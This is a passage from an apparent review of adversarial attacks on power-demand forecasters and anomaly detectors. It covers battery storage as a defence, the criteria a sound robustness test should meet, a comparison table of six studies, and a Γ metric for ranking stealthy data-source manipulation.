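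Batteries can compensate for forecast errors once they occur. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) used data from Texas to simulate an attack on demand forecasts. When the attacker could change past demand and temperature data by up to 5%, generation cost about 17% more over a quarter. With storage, the cost rose only slightly. The harm was concentrated in hours when demand and prices were high, mostly between 11 am and 7 pm.

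The simulated storage could hold about a fifth of the electricity Texas uses in its peak hour. It worked best when forecasts were alternately too high and too low, because it could charge and discharge in turn. An attacker who always pushes the forecast the same way would defeat it. A steady shortfall of 5% of peak demand would drain the storage from full in about four hours. Batteries kept charged for this purpose would also earn less from trading.

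### What a sound test requires

A useful test first specifies which inputs the attacker can change and which break-in would give that access. Someone who has broken into a database could realistically rewrite every reading in the model's input, but someone who has tampered with one meter could not.

The attack should then target the whole system, including the defence. Weak attacks can make almost any model look safe. When Anand and Pappas ran a standard gradient attack on a model that forecasts US births, the error rose only from 379.1 to 379.5. A cruder attack, which rescaled the input as far as the detector was expected to allow, raised it to 922.4. The cruder attack used no gradients, but it used the true future values, which a tester has in historical data but a real attacker would have to estimate.

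The changes must also be physically possible. Sánchez Collado points out that false grid data has to obey electrical laws and the format of the communication protocol. Tests that ignore this can overstate the danger, because ordinary checks would catch the unrealistic attacks. They can also overstate the value of a defence that catches only impossible data.

Researchers usually report one average false-alarm rate, which can hide poor performance in extreme weather. Suppose storms and heatwaves make up 3% of the hours in a year. A detector that gives false alarms in 20% of those hours and 0.4% of the others averages about 1%. More than half of its false alarms would come in extreme weather, when operators are busiest and most need to trust the data. In a sound test, researchers would report the false-alarm rate for those hours separately.

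Finally, the test should measure harm as extra cost, lost load or instability. Kortmann and Cramer showed that an attack with a smaller forecast error can cost a factory more, so a defence that reduces forecast error won't necessarily reduce the harm. The table applies these requirements to the main experiments:

| Study | Inputs the attacker can change | Attack aimed at the defence? | Physically possible changes? | Extreme conditions reported separately? | Main measure of harm |
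|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and Pappas | One customer's past consumption | Yes | Only as far as the detector requires | No | Forecast error |
| Ma and colleagues | All readings, or 40% of them | Only partly | Not checked | No | Forecast error |
| Shi and colleagues | All readings | No | Not checked | For repair only | Forecast error |
| Anand and colleagues | All sensors | Only in the one-sensor system | Yes | No | Error in the estimated state |
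| Li and colleagues, on detectors | 75–90 of 186 readings | Yes | Yes, in the linear model | No | Missed attacks |
| Li and colleagues, on storage | Past demand and temperatures | No | Only a percentage limit | No | Generation cost |

None of the six studies meets every requirement. The only one that measures resource use did not test an attacker who tries to exhaust the battery, and those that attack the defence itself measure only errors or missed attacks. High detection scores from these studies are a reason to try a defence on a particular grid, but they don't predict how well it will work there.

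### Which data sources to test first

A model with many suppliers has too many combinations of sources to test them all. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, developed a way to rank them. For each group of sources that an attacker might control, it calculates the least evidence the detector would see for each unit of harm:

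Γ = min ‖Jb‖, subject to u·b = 1

Here b is the attacker's change, J describes how the detector's residual responds to b, and u describes how the model's output responds to b. When Γ is low, the attacker can change the model's output a lot while barely changing the residual.

Suppose a demand forecaster uses two thermometers, and a detector checks the difference between their readings. If the forecast rises by 5 MW for each degree on either thermometer, an attacker who controls one needs a false 0.2 °C to raise it by 1 MW, so Γ is 0.2. If the weights are 30 and −20 MW per degree instead, Γ is 0.03 for an attacker who controls the first thermometer. An attacker who controls both can raise the readings equally, which leaves the difference unchanged, so Γ is zero with either set of weights.

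Chebolu and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. The detector caught 83% of random changes to a single channel. They also examined combinations that each paired a prediction task with one to four channels. In 65% of these combinations, an attacker could make a small harmful change that the detector would barely register.

They then checked the highest-ranked cases by running real attacks against the whole system that could only scale or shift the compromised signals. The first ten checks found a median of four failures, compared with two when they ranked cases by how close the detector was to an alarm and none when they chose cases at random. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the model's output responds to each group of sources, also found four, so an operator could start with that one.

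Γ also shows where another check would help. In a second test, on crop yields, the detector had harmful blind spots for six of the 31 possible groups of sources. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced that to two, and adding a check on planted area removed the rest. Chebolu and colleagues have not tried the method on a power grid. Because the method assumes small changes, a low Γ is only a reason to test a source. For a demand forecaster, one of the first sources to test would probably be a purchased temperature forecast with nothing to compare it against.
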